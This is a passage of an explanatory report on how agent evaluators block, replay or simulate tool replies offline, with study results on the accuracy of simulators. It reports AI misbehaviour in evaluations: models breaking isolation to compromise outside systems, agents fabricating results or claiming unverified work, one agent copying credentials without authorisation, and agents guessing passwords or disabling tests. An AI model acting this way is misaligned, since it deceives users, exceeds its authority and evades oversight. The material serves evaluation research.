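# Blocking external requests or inventing replies when AI agents are tested offline

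## What answers when an agent under test calls a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the replies and choosing its next step. A tool call is a structured request from the agent to a program, such as a shell command, a search or a message to a web service. Developers test agents before release to find out what they can do and how they might misbehave. Many of these tests take place in an offline environment, where the agent can still call its tools but cannot act on live systems. The test machine can answer some calls itself, such as a request to open a file on its own disk. Other calls are external requests, whose true reply depends on a system outside the test environment, so the evaluator has to decide what the agent will read in place of that reply.

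The evaluator can block the request, so that the agent receives an error, a timeout or a refusal. Alternatively, a tool simulator, a program or second language model standing in for the real tool, can invent a reply. Several test designs from 2025 and 2026 combine these two options with real execution and recorded replies. An agent acts on what it reads, so a test is informative about deployment only to the extent that the replies lead the agent through situations it would also meet there.

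### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness, a program around the model, sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single turn of conversation can contain hundreds of calls.

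Tool replies are the model's only view of the system it is working on. In Codex, each tool output is an item in a list and carries the identifier of the call it answers. The item has the same format whether its text came from a server, a stored record or another language model. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one unless the harness has compressed the conversation, so a wrong reply early in a run can affect every later decision.

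Suppose a company's nightly report job has stopped working, and a user asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent reads the job's configuration file from the local disk, learns that an internal status service tracks where finished reports go, and queries that service. In deployment, the service returns "permission denied" because the agent's account is not allowed to see the information, so the agent stops and asks the user what to do. If the service had returned a different response, the agent might have uploaded a file next.

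### Why a reply depends on state

The reply "permission denied" depends on state, which is everything behind a tool that can affect its output, including files, databases, permissions and earlier actions. The same query might have succeeded from another account, or from the same account a week later. In the made-up run, the state that determines the reply is a list of access rights on a server that the test environment does not contain.

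State can also differ without any sign of it in the replies. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, and executed the recorded code again in 284 isolated attempts. They compared the printed output, database changes and test verdicts with the originals. With the declared settings reconstructed, 42 of the 71 runs passed these checks; when the researchers also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 did. In one pair of runs, an identical call returned matching responses but had different effects on the database rows. An agent would have no reason to suspect this until a later call read the affected rows. The audit covers only failed runs from one benchmark, and Liu and Lu did not estimate how often such differences would change the outcome of an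 evaluation. But AppWorld is a closed environment, and the researchers had all of its code and data, while an evaluator who has to reconstruct someone else's live service starts with much less.

Changing state is also one reason agent failures are hard to reproduce. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lists it with two others: the model's output varies from one query to the next, and a second attempt at a long task rarely follows the same path.

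### Reading, changing and reaching outside

How an evaluator can treat a call depends partly on whether the call only reads something or also changes it, and on whether the test environment holds what is needed to answer. In the made-up run, opening the configuration file is a local read, and correcting a line in it would be a local change. The status query is an external read, and the upload would change something on an external system.

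The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which agents reach file stores, databases and web services. A server that follows it can label each tool as read-only or not, and as confined to a closed domain or open to outside entities. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses that these labels are hints. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Many servers carry no labels, in which case the standard's defaults treat a tool as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, and reaches outside entities. For a guarantee, the project points to network controls or sandboxing.

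"External" has no fixed meaning either. The Model Context Protocol post notes that it may refer to anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a corporate network. For an evaluator, the relevant meaning is anything outside the test environment, and the evaluator can change what that environment includes. The status service is external if the environment contains only the code repository, but not if the evaluator installs a working copy of the service with its database and accounts.

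A harness may sandbox only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, the restricted space in which commands run, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, so an evaluator who isolates only the shell has not isolated those tools.

External reads can make up most of an agent's work. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on 121 live MCP servers, in which 88% of the tasks read live data and 12% change a server's state. A deployed agent's traffic may look different, but a policy that covered only dangerous changes would leave the calls in most of these tasks unanswered.

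### Five sources of a reply

A reply can come from the live system, a real program running inside the test environment, a record, a tool simulator, or whatever stopped the call. The table applies each source to the status query in the made-up run.

| Source | What produces the reply | What the agent reads after its status query |
|---|---|---|
| Live system | The real service, at the time of the test | "permission denied", if the agent's rights are the same as in deployment |
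| Local execution | A real program working on a copy of the state | "permission denied", if the copy includes the access rights |
| Replay | A recorded real reply to the same call or an equivalent one | "permission denied", if the record contains such a call |
| Invented reply | A tool simulator | "healthy", with a storage address |
| Blocking | The network or the harness | "could not resolve host" |

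The last two rows are examples of what might come back. A simulator given good information about the agent's permissions could also have produced "permission denied", and a block can leave the agent waiting a long time without a reply. If a reply in the test differs from the deployment reply and changes the agent's next step, the run has reached a divergence. "Could not resolve host" looks like a network fault, which the agent may try to diagnose. "Healthy" removes the reason to consult the user, and the storage address gives the agent somewhere to send a file.

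A single simulator can get its replies from several sources. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has a simulator that intercepts tool calls, documented in *Environment simulation for evaluations*. For each tool on its list, the simulator first looks for an error or a fixed reply that the developer wrote in advance. If there is none, a language model generates a reply from the tool's specification and a store of what has been created so far in the session. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that returns a recorded reply, adapts one, or returns an error, depending on how closely the agent's call resembles a recorded call.

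An error message can result from blocking or be an invented reply. "Could not resolve host" accurately describes a test machine without a network. "Payment declined", one of the errors in ADK's examples, is invented because no payment company made that decision. An agent might reasonably respond by asking the customer for another card.

Software that evaluators use for offline tests can also let calls through. In ADK's simulator, any tool that the developer leaves off the list runs for real. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a system for recording agent runs and replaying them as evidence. Its replay mode made no live call to a language model in any of ten trials, which was the property under test, but only two of the ten ran to completion. The researchers found that this was because the system replayed stored replies from the model but not from the tools. In a direct check, the replayed process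 received the model's stored response and then tried to open a real network connection to the recorded host, even though a reply to that call was also stored.

### The case against live access

If the live system answers, nobody has to model it. However, ADK's documentation describes live tools in tests as slow, costly or unreliable. Side effects are a more serious problem, because an agent that sends a message, places an order or deletes a record during a test has really done so, and an evaluation may repeat the same task hundreds of times. For this reason, Kamiński and colleagues require a sandbox for any server that can write data.

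Live data also makes models harder to compare, because a price or the contents of a table can change between runs, so two models may not get the same task. Kamiński and colleagues collect their tasks on live servers but score the agents by replay, because live scores would depend on the date of the run. Replay covers only calls with a recorded counterpart. Any other call returns an error, so an agent fails the task if it finds a valid route that the recorded run never took.

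Answering tool calls is harder when a test starts in the middle of an old conversation. Some evaluators use resampling, which keeps the start of a recorded conversation and has a new model generate the rest. The live systems have changed since the recording, so a file that the agent opened in the recorded part may no longer exist, and a service that was down may be up again. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that one agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository, network responses and temporary failures. OpenAI judged real tool access in this setting difficult and "potentially dangerous", and when it simulated the traffic of its internal coding agents, it had another language model supply the tool replies.

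If evaluators block access to the live system, they have to reproduce its state some other way, which is also difficult. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), names poor reproduction of state-dependent tools as one possible source of error in its forecasts.

Live access can also make a safety test cause the harm it is meant to detect. An agent tested on whether it would send confidential records to the wrong place, for example, can fail only by actually sending them. The risk is greater in tests of hacking ability, because developers often run them without the safeguards that protect the released product.

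Incidents in 2026 showed that the risk is real. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models under cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later added a fourth incident. In all four, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

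Only the last of these cases bears directly on the deliberate choice to allow live access. The others were failures of isolation, and they show that testers can't assume an environment is offline without checking. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, except for a connection to the model's own interface, and to verify this configuration before every evaluation. It acknowledges that some evaluations may need the internet, and it called for a wider discussion in the field about how much risk is justified for more realism.

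### Results that the agent makes up

An invented reply comes from the test environment, but agents can also make up results themselves, for instance by telling the user that all tests passed when they never ran any. The two are easy to confuse because people call both fabricated or hallucinated tool output. OpenAI counts lying about tools among the 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour whose frequency it tries to forecast. It also found a related behaviour in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search.

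An evaluator can usually separate these cases by reading the record of the run. A reply from the environment, real or invented, appears there as the output of a particular call. A result that the agent made up appears only in the agent's own message, with no tool output to support it or with output that contradicts it. Suppose the tool simulator invents the reply "healthy" and the agent tells its user that the status service is healthy. The agent has faithfully reported what it read, and the false statement came from the simulator. If the evaluator instead blocks the query, and the agent reads "could not resolve host" but still tells the user that the service is healthy, the false statement came from the agent. The final message is identical in both runs, so a grader who sees only that message will either blame the agent for the simulator's error or miss a real case of deception.

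## What does an agent do when its external requests are blocked?

In the report-job example, the agent's status query would return "permission denied" in deployment. On a test machine without a network, the agent gets "could not resolve host" instead. It might report the error and stop, or it might retry, look for the answer in local files, search for another way to reach the service, or declare the job repaired without checking. Its choice depends on the model, on how the block appears to the agent, and on whether the test offers an acceptable way to stop.

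### What the agent sees

The simplest way to block requests is to run the agent on a machine with no network route. A request to a named host fails because nothing can translate the name into an address, and a request to a numeric address fails with an error such as "network unreachable".

A coding agent with no internet access cannot download packages, so an evaluator may instead allow only a listed set of addresses. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) put 12 coding agents behind a proxy that permitted 205 domains. A request to any other domain returned a bare HTTP 403, the standard web code for "forbidden", and a direct connection that skipped the proxy failed as "refused". The researchers did not tell the agents about the list, so each agent discovered the limits when its requests failed.

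A tool can also be missing. If the evaluator removes it before the run, the agent sees a shorter tool list and may never learn that the tool exists. If it disappears during the run, the agent's next call to it returns an error.

If a request times out, the agent waits and then reads an error. Some calls never return. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fault injector for MCP tools that can leave a call hanging indefinitely, so every task needed a time limit.

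A blocked request can return an explicit policy message that identifies the restriction. In the experiments of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate between coding agents and a service returned a 403 and the label "blocked_by_gate" for forbidden requests. *AC4A* (2026) presents an access-control system whose error message describes the denied access. The developer also specifies in the agent's system prompt whether it should ask the user for permission, retry or skip the step. The agent's response to a refusal therefore depends partly on that instruction, so a test that omits it does not test the same agent.

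| Form of block | What the agent might read after its status query | What remains unclear to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No network route | "could not resolve host" | Whether the address is wrong, the service is gone or the machine is offline |
| List of permitted addresses | "403" | Whether the network or the service refused the request |
| Tool removed during the run | "tool not available" | Whether another tool can do the same job |
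| Timeout | Nothing for a while, then "timed out" | Whether a second attempt would work |
| Policy message | "blocked by policy" | Who could grant an exception |

### Claiming work that never happened

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) introduced the Flaky Tools test as part of a suite that measures how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor did worse on Flaky Tools with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its model family, than with its predecessor GPT-5.5, mainly because the monitor missed more cases where the behaviour occurred.

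OpenAI then reviewed some of the misses. In them, GPT-5.6 Sol recognises that its tools are unavailable, but in its reasoning it often treats the failure as temporary, considers speculative workarounds or plans to disclose the problem. Its final answer may still present unverified work as completed, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning doesn't have access to that answer. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had been applied.

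These results concern detection, and the card does not include a rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol misreports its work on Flaky Tools. The reviewed cases are ones that the monitor had missed. They do show that a model can identify a tool failure, plan to disclose it, and still leave it out.

The best source for rates is *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a fault-injection study, in which researchers make a tool fail on purpose and grade what the agent does next. The researchers gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks on real files, databases and a local web server. In each faulted run, they targeted one tool call with one of nine faults and compared the final answer with the known correct one. Of 2,100 such runs, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. Results for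 the faults closest to blocking appear below, with partial data for comparison.

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |

Agents fabricated results most often when the tool returned a plausible but incomplete reply. When the point of failure was held fixed and only the reply changed, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. On this evidence, a block is one of the safer failures, but an agent that invents a result after one in six or seven denials is not reliable. A short instruction to report unavailable data cut fabrication after a permission denial from about 15% to 6%.

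The timeout and network rows overstate how well a blocked agent does. Kaynar and colleagues let half of all retries succeed for these two faults, and they designed every task with another route to the answer. With a permanent block, no retry succeeds and there may be no other route, so fewer runs could end correctly. The study doesn't show how many of the rest would end in an honest report. The permission-denied row is a better guide to a permanent block. Fabrication also varied by model, from 5.5% of runs across all faults for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small and much older Llama-3.1-8B.

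In a simpler setting, signalled errors led to almost no dishonesty. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked for single values, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply, and set the tool never to supply them. Under a deployment-style prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers when the tool's reply carried an error status, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the reply reported success and contained a redacted value. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap between zero here and 15.3% for permission denials in the other study. An agent halfway through a longer job has other material it can use to build an answer, while an agent that fails to look up a single balance has none.

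Agents usually notice a block. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and found that six models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when a tool returned a plausible wrong value.

Agents sometimes give unsupported answers even when nothing is blocked. Iannillo and colleagues counted runs in which the agent gave a plausible answer with no tool evidence to support it. They found 27 in 450 runs with injected faults and 21 in 450 runs in which the injector passed everything through unchanged. Without the unblocked runs for comparison, an evaluator would have attributed nearly all of the 27 to the faults.

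### Persistence and workarounds

An agent may know that it is stuck and carry on anyway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured this with eight models on 102 software repair tasks. The tasks were solvable until the researchers broke the environment, for instance by making the source files read-only or a required package impossible to download. Each run was limited to 80 steps. For each type of obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what an agent had to observe before it could conclude that it could not finish without outside help, and a program marked the step at which the agent had observed it.

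In tasks with an obstacle that required outside help, 98.6% of runs reached the obstacle, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. The interface would have let them stop and submit their work marked as unverified.

In 3.89% of runs, the agent persisted after it had sufficient evidence and made at least one unsafe request, such as guessing a password, trying to read protected credentials or disabling the tests it was supposed to pass. The researchers detected no unsafe requests before the agent had that evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 18.0%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.2%.

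When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. But in only ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared. A blocked test that gives the agent no way to ask for help therefore partly measures the effect of that restriction. If the deployed agent can consult its user, the test should let it do the same.

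The study covers only code repair, and most of its obstacles were local, such as file permissions, so its rates may not apply to blocked external requests. But work in other settings points the same way. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) let 11 models choose between tools with narrower and broader powers, and found that tool failures led many of them to choose more powerful tools than the task needed. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office software, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a "channel not found" error by posting the message to a different recipient, then reported that the message had reached the intended one.

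OpenAI's card describes a similar case from real internal traffic, in which a remote job could not read its files. The user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep the work running. The model searched for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job, although the user had not authorised it to find or move them. This was not a blocking experiment, and one case doesn't show how often this happens; OpenAI describes the absolute rates of such behaviour as low. It attributes misalignment in coding work to a mixture of eagerness to finish and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed, and a blocked request would seem to bring out both.

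Williams and colleagues write that "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment". They give no figure for this, and mention it to explain why a simulation should reproduce the failures that occurred in the original run. But the observation comes from a developer with access to a great deal of agent traffic, and it is consistent with the experiments.

### When the refusal is explicit

Ambiguity may encourage an agent to keep trying, and small experiments suggest that a clear refusal helps it stop. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents that met the gate on a blocked path stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs. Across all the gated scenarios, agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped every attempt. All five steps involved the same combination of agent software and model. In one of these runs, the agent sent seven forbidden requests before it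 reported that it needed confirmation.

A notice denying access can stop agents even when nothing enforces it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server. The login worked, but the server displayed a notice denying access to agents, and every agent stopped. When the system prompt added that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o stopped in only 20% of runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still stopped every time. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact figure matters less than the effect of adding one sentence of context. If an evaluator copies the refusal but not the surrounding instructions, the agent may respond differently than it would in deployment.

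### Substitutes and lost ability

A competent engineer would often retry a failed request or look for a substitute. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder (2026) found that adding a retry step raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. Retrying is useless against a permanent block. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 denied requests, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a restriction on the agent's privileges.

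When only some requests are blocked, an agent may still find legitimate substitutes. For example, an agent that could not reach the usual archive for the R programming language could install the same packages from a permitted one. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs of a single agent on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds of this kind, such as building a tool from source code or finding replacement data. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

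Across all 12 agents and 89 tasks, the strictest policy lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Seven tasks became impossible because the policy forbade something they required. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents hardly ever gave up early. In most of the additional failures, they ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. The policy also restricted file access and privileges, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from the network list alone. A complete network block would probably lower success further, since the reference solutions for 36 of the 89 tasks use at least one outside domain.

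It isn't always obvious which workarounds are legitimate. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change the permissions on a file they could not read, and DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The researchers counted the permission change as a repair. If an administrator had deliberately locked the file on a company server, the same command would be a breach. A grader therefore needs to know what the agent was authorised to do, which the blocked call alone does not show.

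### What blocking gains and loses

The main argument for blocking requests is that it keeps the agent contained, though the incidents of 2026 showed that this works only if the isolation holds. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues tested every restriction, including by trying to bypass it, and discarded the environment if a check failed.

Blocking is also repeatable, since a missing network route behaves the same way each time, but the agent's behavior may still vary. Kraishan found that two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault in either, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A timeout made no clear difference to that rate, while a missing tool lowered it to 39.9%. Someone who compares only one blocked run with one unblocked run could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the block.

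A block also gives the agent no false information about the outside world, as long as the error message describes what happened. "Could not resolve host" doesn't indicate what state the status service is in. A bare 403 from a proxy can mislead the agent, which may conclude that the service rejected its account and start looking for one with more access.

But blocking requests can make an agent seem less capable than it is, which matters most if the evaluation is meant to show what a model can do. An agent that fails a task because it could not download a package may still be capable of the task, and of harmful tasks that need the same package.

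Misconduct, such as searching for credentials after a failed request, is harder to interpret. The case from OpenAI's internal traffic suggests that it isn't just a product of artificial obstacles, since the obstacle there arose in ordinary work. But when a test blocks every external request, the agent faces failure far more often than it would in deployment. The test can still show that a model is disposed to work around obstacles, though the rate of misconduct it measures will be a poor forecast of the rate in use.

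Blocking also hides what the agent would have done with access. If the status query fails, the evaluator never learns whether the agent would have uploaded a confidential report to the address in a successful reply. Logs help a little, because a forbidden request shows what the agent intended even if it is blocked, but they may omit important details. The gate in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, for example, recorded the type and destination of each request but not its contents. Logs also can't include the requests an agent would have made after a reply it never received. The absence of forbidden requests in a blocked test is therefore only weak evidence of how the agent would behave with working tools.

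### When a block is faithful

These objections are much weaker if the agent would have met the same obstacle in deployment. Many companies restrict what software on their machines can connect to, and Davidovich and colleagues adapted their list of permitted domains from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For an agent that will work behind such a list, the restricted test is realistic, and testing it on an open network would overstate its ability.

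A block can also reproduce a real failure. If the status service was down when the original user made the request, an error is the correct reply. The block also has to last as long as the original failure. If the service failed once and then recovered, a retry would have worked, but under a permanent block the same sensible retry only wastes steps.

There is some evidence from how tools fail in practice that an error is a realistic reply. Iannillo and colleagues classified problem reports from 1,774 public projects that provide MCP tools. In the resulting profile of failures, 71.2% were explicit errors and 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed the cause. However, people are more likely to report faults that persist, and the profile describes the mix of failures, not how often calls fail. It therefore doesn't support a test in which every external call fails.

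In the report-job example, an agent with no network route may spend its next steps on the machine's network settings, which are unrelated to the job's real problem. It may then find an old destination in a local log, write it into the configuration file and tell the user that the job is fixed. An evaluator who knows the permissions of the agent's account could instead block the request and have the harness return "permission denied". The agent would then get the same message as in deployment and have the same reason to ask its user, without contacting the real service. But the message would be false if an administrator had since granted the account access.

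## How are tool replies invented, and how accurate are they?

Evaluators use a tool simulator, usually a language model, to answer calls that nobody planned for. A harness can return "permission denied" to every status query without any information about the status service, but that reply no longer makes sense if the agent asks for access, receives it and tries again. ToolEmu, a test system from 2023, was an early example of the simulator method, and toolkits such as ADK now include tool simulators.

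### From call to reply

Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, the documentation of another agent toolkit, describes a simple version. The developer gives the tool's name, its purpose, the arguments it accepts and the fields its reply should contain. The function that would do the real work can stay empty, because the simulator never runs it. When the agent calls the tool, the simulator builds a prompt from this description, the call's arguments and the state information it has. A language model then writes a reply, and the simulator checks that it has the required fields.

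Information about the state comes from two places. The developer can write a starting description in ordinary language, such as a room at 68°F with the heating off. The simulator also keeps a history of earlier calls and replies, which related tools can share. In the documentation's example, one tool sets the heating and another reads a sensor in the same room. Unless they share a history, the model generating the sensor's replies has no record that the agent has just turned the heating up, and may keep reporting 68°F.

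*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful design. To get large numbers of practice tools for training agents, the researchers had a language model invent them and kept 73,883 after filtering. The simulator receives each tool's specification, which covers its arguments, error messages and reply format, along with a record of the current state, called metadata. For an airline booking tool, the record might contain the number of seats left on each flight.

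Suppose an evaluator simulated the status service from the report-job example in this way. The agent's query would go through these steps:

1. Ordinary code checks that the tool exists, that the call contains every required argument and that each argument has the right type.
2. A language model checks conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether the named job appears in the state record or whether two dates contradict each other. If the call fails a check, the simulator returns an error for the first problem and stops.
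3. If the call is valid, the language model writes the reply. Where the state record bears on the call, the model has to work out the answer from it. Otherwise, it makes up realistic data in the required format.
4. A language model acting as a judge compares the reply with the specification and the call. If it finds a fault, the simulator can try again.
5. After a successful call, the system updates the state record with the tool's output, so that the next call starts from the changed state.

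The outcome depends on whether the state record lists the rights of the agent's account. If it does, the check on meaning should produce "permission denied". If it doesn't, the call looks valid and the model makes up a status, so a simulator can return "healthy" even when it follows all its instructions.

### How often the replies are right

Castellani and colleagues tested their simulator with four kinds of call: malformed calls, calls that broke one of the tool's rules, valid calls for information missing from the state record, and valid calls whose answer was in the record. Of 698 replies, 97% were correct. Most of the replies, 498, were to calls whose answer was in the record, and 98% of those were correct. The researchers checked the other 200 by hand and found 94% correct.

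The simulator was also tested on 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as ordinary programs, so the right answer is known. When both started from the same state, the simulator's reply matched the program's on 151 of 161 calls (94%), including every call for 14 of the tools. Most of the mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool checks the login before or after the arguments. The order matters because an agent that reads "invalid argument" will try a different fix from one that reads "not logged in".

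A larger test, judged by a language model, gave lower figures. The simulator correctly handled 95.9% of malformed calls, 83.6% of calls that broke a rule and 82.5% of valid calls, or 86.2% overall. The paper also reports 94% overall for this kind of stress test and does not explain the difference.

Even at the higher rate of 94% correct replies, a simulator would complete a run of 20 calls without an error only 29% of the time if errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster in certain tools. In the stress test, 57% of tools produced no wrong replies in eight to ten calls, while about 10% produced two or more. An evaluator would therefore see many runs without errors, but a few tools would regularly give the agent wrong replies.

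In 58.3% of the mistakes, the simulator invented an error in response to a valid call. In another 31.5%, the status was right but the data was wrong or malformed, and in 10.0% the simulator accepted a call it should have rejected. Castellani and colleagues consider this mix good for producing training data, because a false rejection leads to another attempt, whereas a false acceptance would enter the data unnoticed. The mix is worse for a safety test, because if the judge misses an invented error, the agent faces an obstacle it would not meet in deployment, and blocked agents sometimes guess passwords or make up results.

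The tools that Castellani and colleagues generated don't exist outside the project, so a reply counts as correct if it fits the specification and the state record. Most errors on valid calls arose because the specification did not cover the case and the simulator had to guess. The researchers dropped the affected tools, but an evaluator can't drop a poorly documented tool if the deployed agent relies on it.

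### Form, content and state

An invented reply can be right in some respects and wrong in others. Its form is right if it has the fields, style and kinds of value that the real tool would return. Its content is right if the values match those the real tool would have returned. Its state is right if it is consistent with the effects of earlier calls and the simulator carries forward any changes the current call would have made.

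*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a well-formed reply with invented content. An agent working for an airline requested a customer's details from a simulator that had no customer database. In its reasoning, the simulator's model drew on a reservation from earlier in the conversation and decided it could fill the other fields with plausible data. It returned a complete profile, including an email address, a home address and a date of birth. The profile has no visible errors and may be consistent with everything the agent has read so far. But if the agent has to verify the customer's identity by date of birth, the outcome depends on a date the simulator made up.

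Errors of state are easiest to see when an agent writes something and then reads it back. Suppose the report-job agent uploads last night's report and then asks for a list of the files in the destination folder. The simulator returns five files with sensible names, sizes and dates, and all five really are in the folder, but the new report is missing. The agent may conclude that the upload failed and send the report again, or send it somewhere else.

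A simulator can lose a write in this way because its history is too short. By default, Strands Agents keeps only the last 20 calls for each group of related tools. If the agent uploads the report, makes 20 more calls to tools in that group and then lists the folder, the upload is no longer in the prompt. The simulator includes the starting description in every prompt, so the model may well describe the folder as it was before the upload. Developers can raise the limit, but they have to know that a run will need it.

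The same documentation suggests giving the simulator a statistical summary of a sales database instead of the data itself. The replies can then have realistic averages and ranges without exposing any real record. An evaluator can use these replies to test whether an agent can write a query, but not to find out what the agent would do if it learned a particular region's actual sales, because the summary doesn't determine that figure.

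### Where language models lose track of changes

An explicit state record solves the problem of a short history only if the simulator updates it correctly. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do this. They ran tools written as ordinary code in 191 small environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds, and recorded the reply to each call and the state before and after the call. They selected 400 samples from these recordings, covering 167 of the environments. The correct answers come from running the code, so no language model had to judge what the tool should have done.

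For each sample, a model received the complete state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's source code. It had to predict the reply and list every change to the state. A program then applied the predicted changes to the earlier state, and the prediction passed if the result exactly matched the real state after the call. The researchers call this measure Config Match. A separate measure, Feedback Match, requires the predicted reply to be identical to the real one.

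The tests covered seven leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Changes made by the real call | Samples | Correct state afterwards | Identical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 66–84% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

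The models almost never invented a change when nothing should have changed. When a call did change something, they predicted the new state correctly in only 10% to 23% of samples. With a single change, 36% to 72% of predictions were right, but with five changes no model exceeded 4%, and many predictions listed no changes. Some models did better again with seven or more changes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to bulk operations that make the same edit to many records, which are easier to predict than several different edits.

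Some of the variation in the replies is in formatting. On calls that should fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the state right every time but reproduced the exact reply only 15% of the time, because it returned the error message without the structure that should surround it. An agent reading the message might not notice the difference, but a script that expected the structure would break.

Models got the state wrong partly because they overlooked side effects, meaning changes a call makes beyond its main job, and couldn't predict values that come from the clock when the code runs. Most worrying for an evaluator, a model could return the right reply and still get the state wrong. For four of the seven models, between 50% and 64% of the failures on calls with three or more changes came with a perfect reply. In the report-job example, the simulated upload might return "success", as the real service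 would, while the simulator fails to record that the service also replaced yesterday's file. The agent would have no sign of the error until it tried to open that file.

Differences in scoring can explain why these results conflict with the accuracy of about 94% that Castellani and colleagues report for SynthTools. They judged SynthTools mainly on its replies, whereas EnvSimBench also tests the state after each reply, so a simulator can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

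The state scores are also strict, because one wrong timestamp makes the whole state count as wrong, even if the agent would never read it. At a score of 20%, some of the other 80% of simulated states might therefore not mislead anyone. Some of the finer breakdowns are based on only four to six samples. The main results also come from models with extended reasoning turned off, and a model allowed to reason through the code might do better.

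In other respects, the test is easier than a real evaluation. Each sample starts from a correct state, so one mistake can't cause another, and the model can read the tool's code. Evaluators sometimes have recorded runs and code to give a simulator, but they rarely have a complete record of a live service's state.

Specialised training helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this task. It predicted the right state in 45.3% of all samples, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven much larger models. Its accuracy, like theirs, was close to zero on most calls with five or more changes.

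### Fixed replies and simulators written as code

Evaluators can produce tool replies without prompting a general language model each time. The alternatives store state in different places, which affects what the agent sees if, for example, it uploads a file and then lists the folder.

| Design | What carries the state | Folder listing after the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Nothing | The same list as before |
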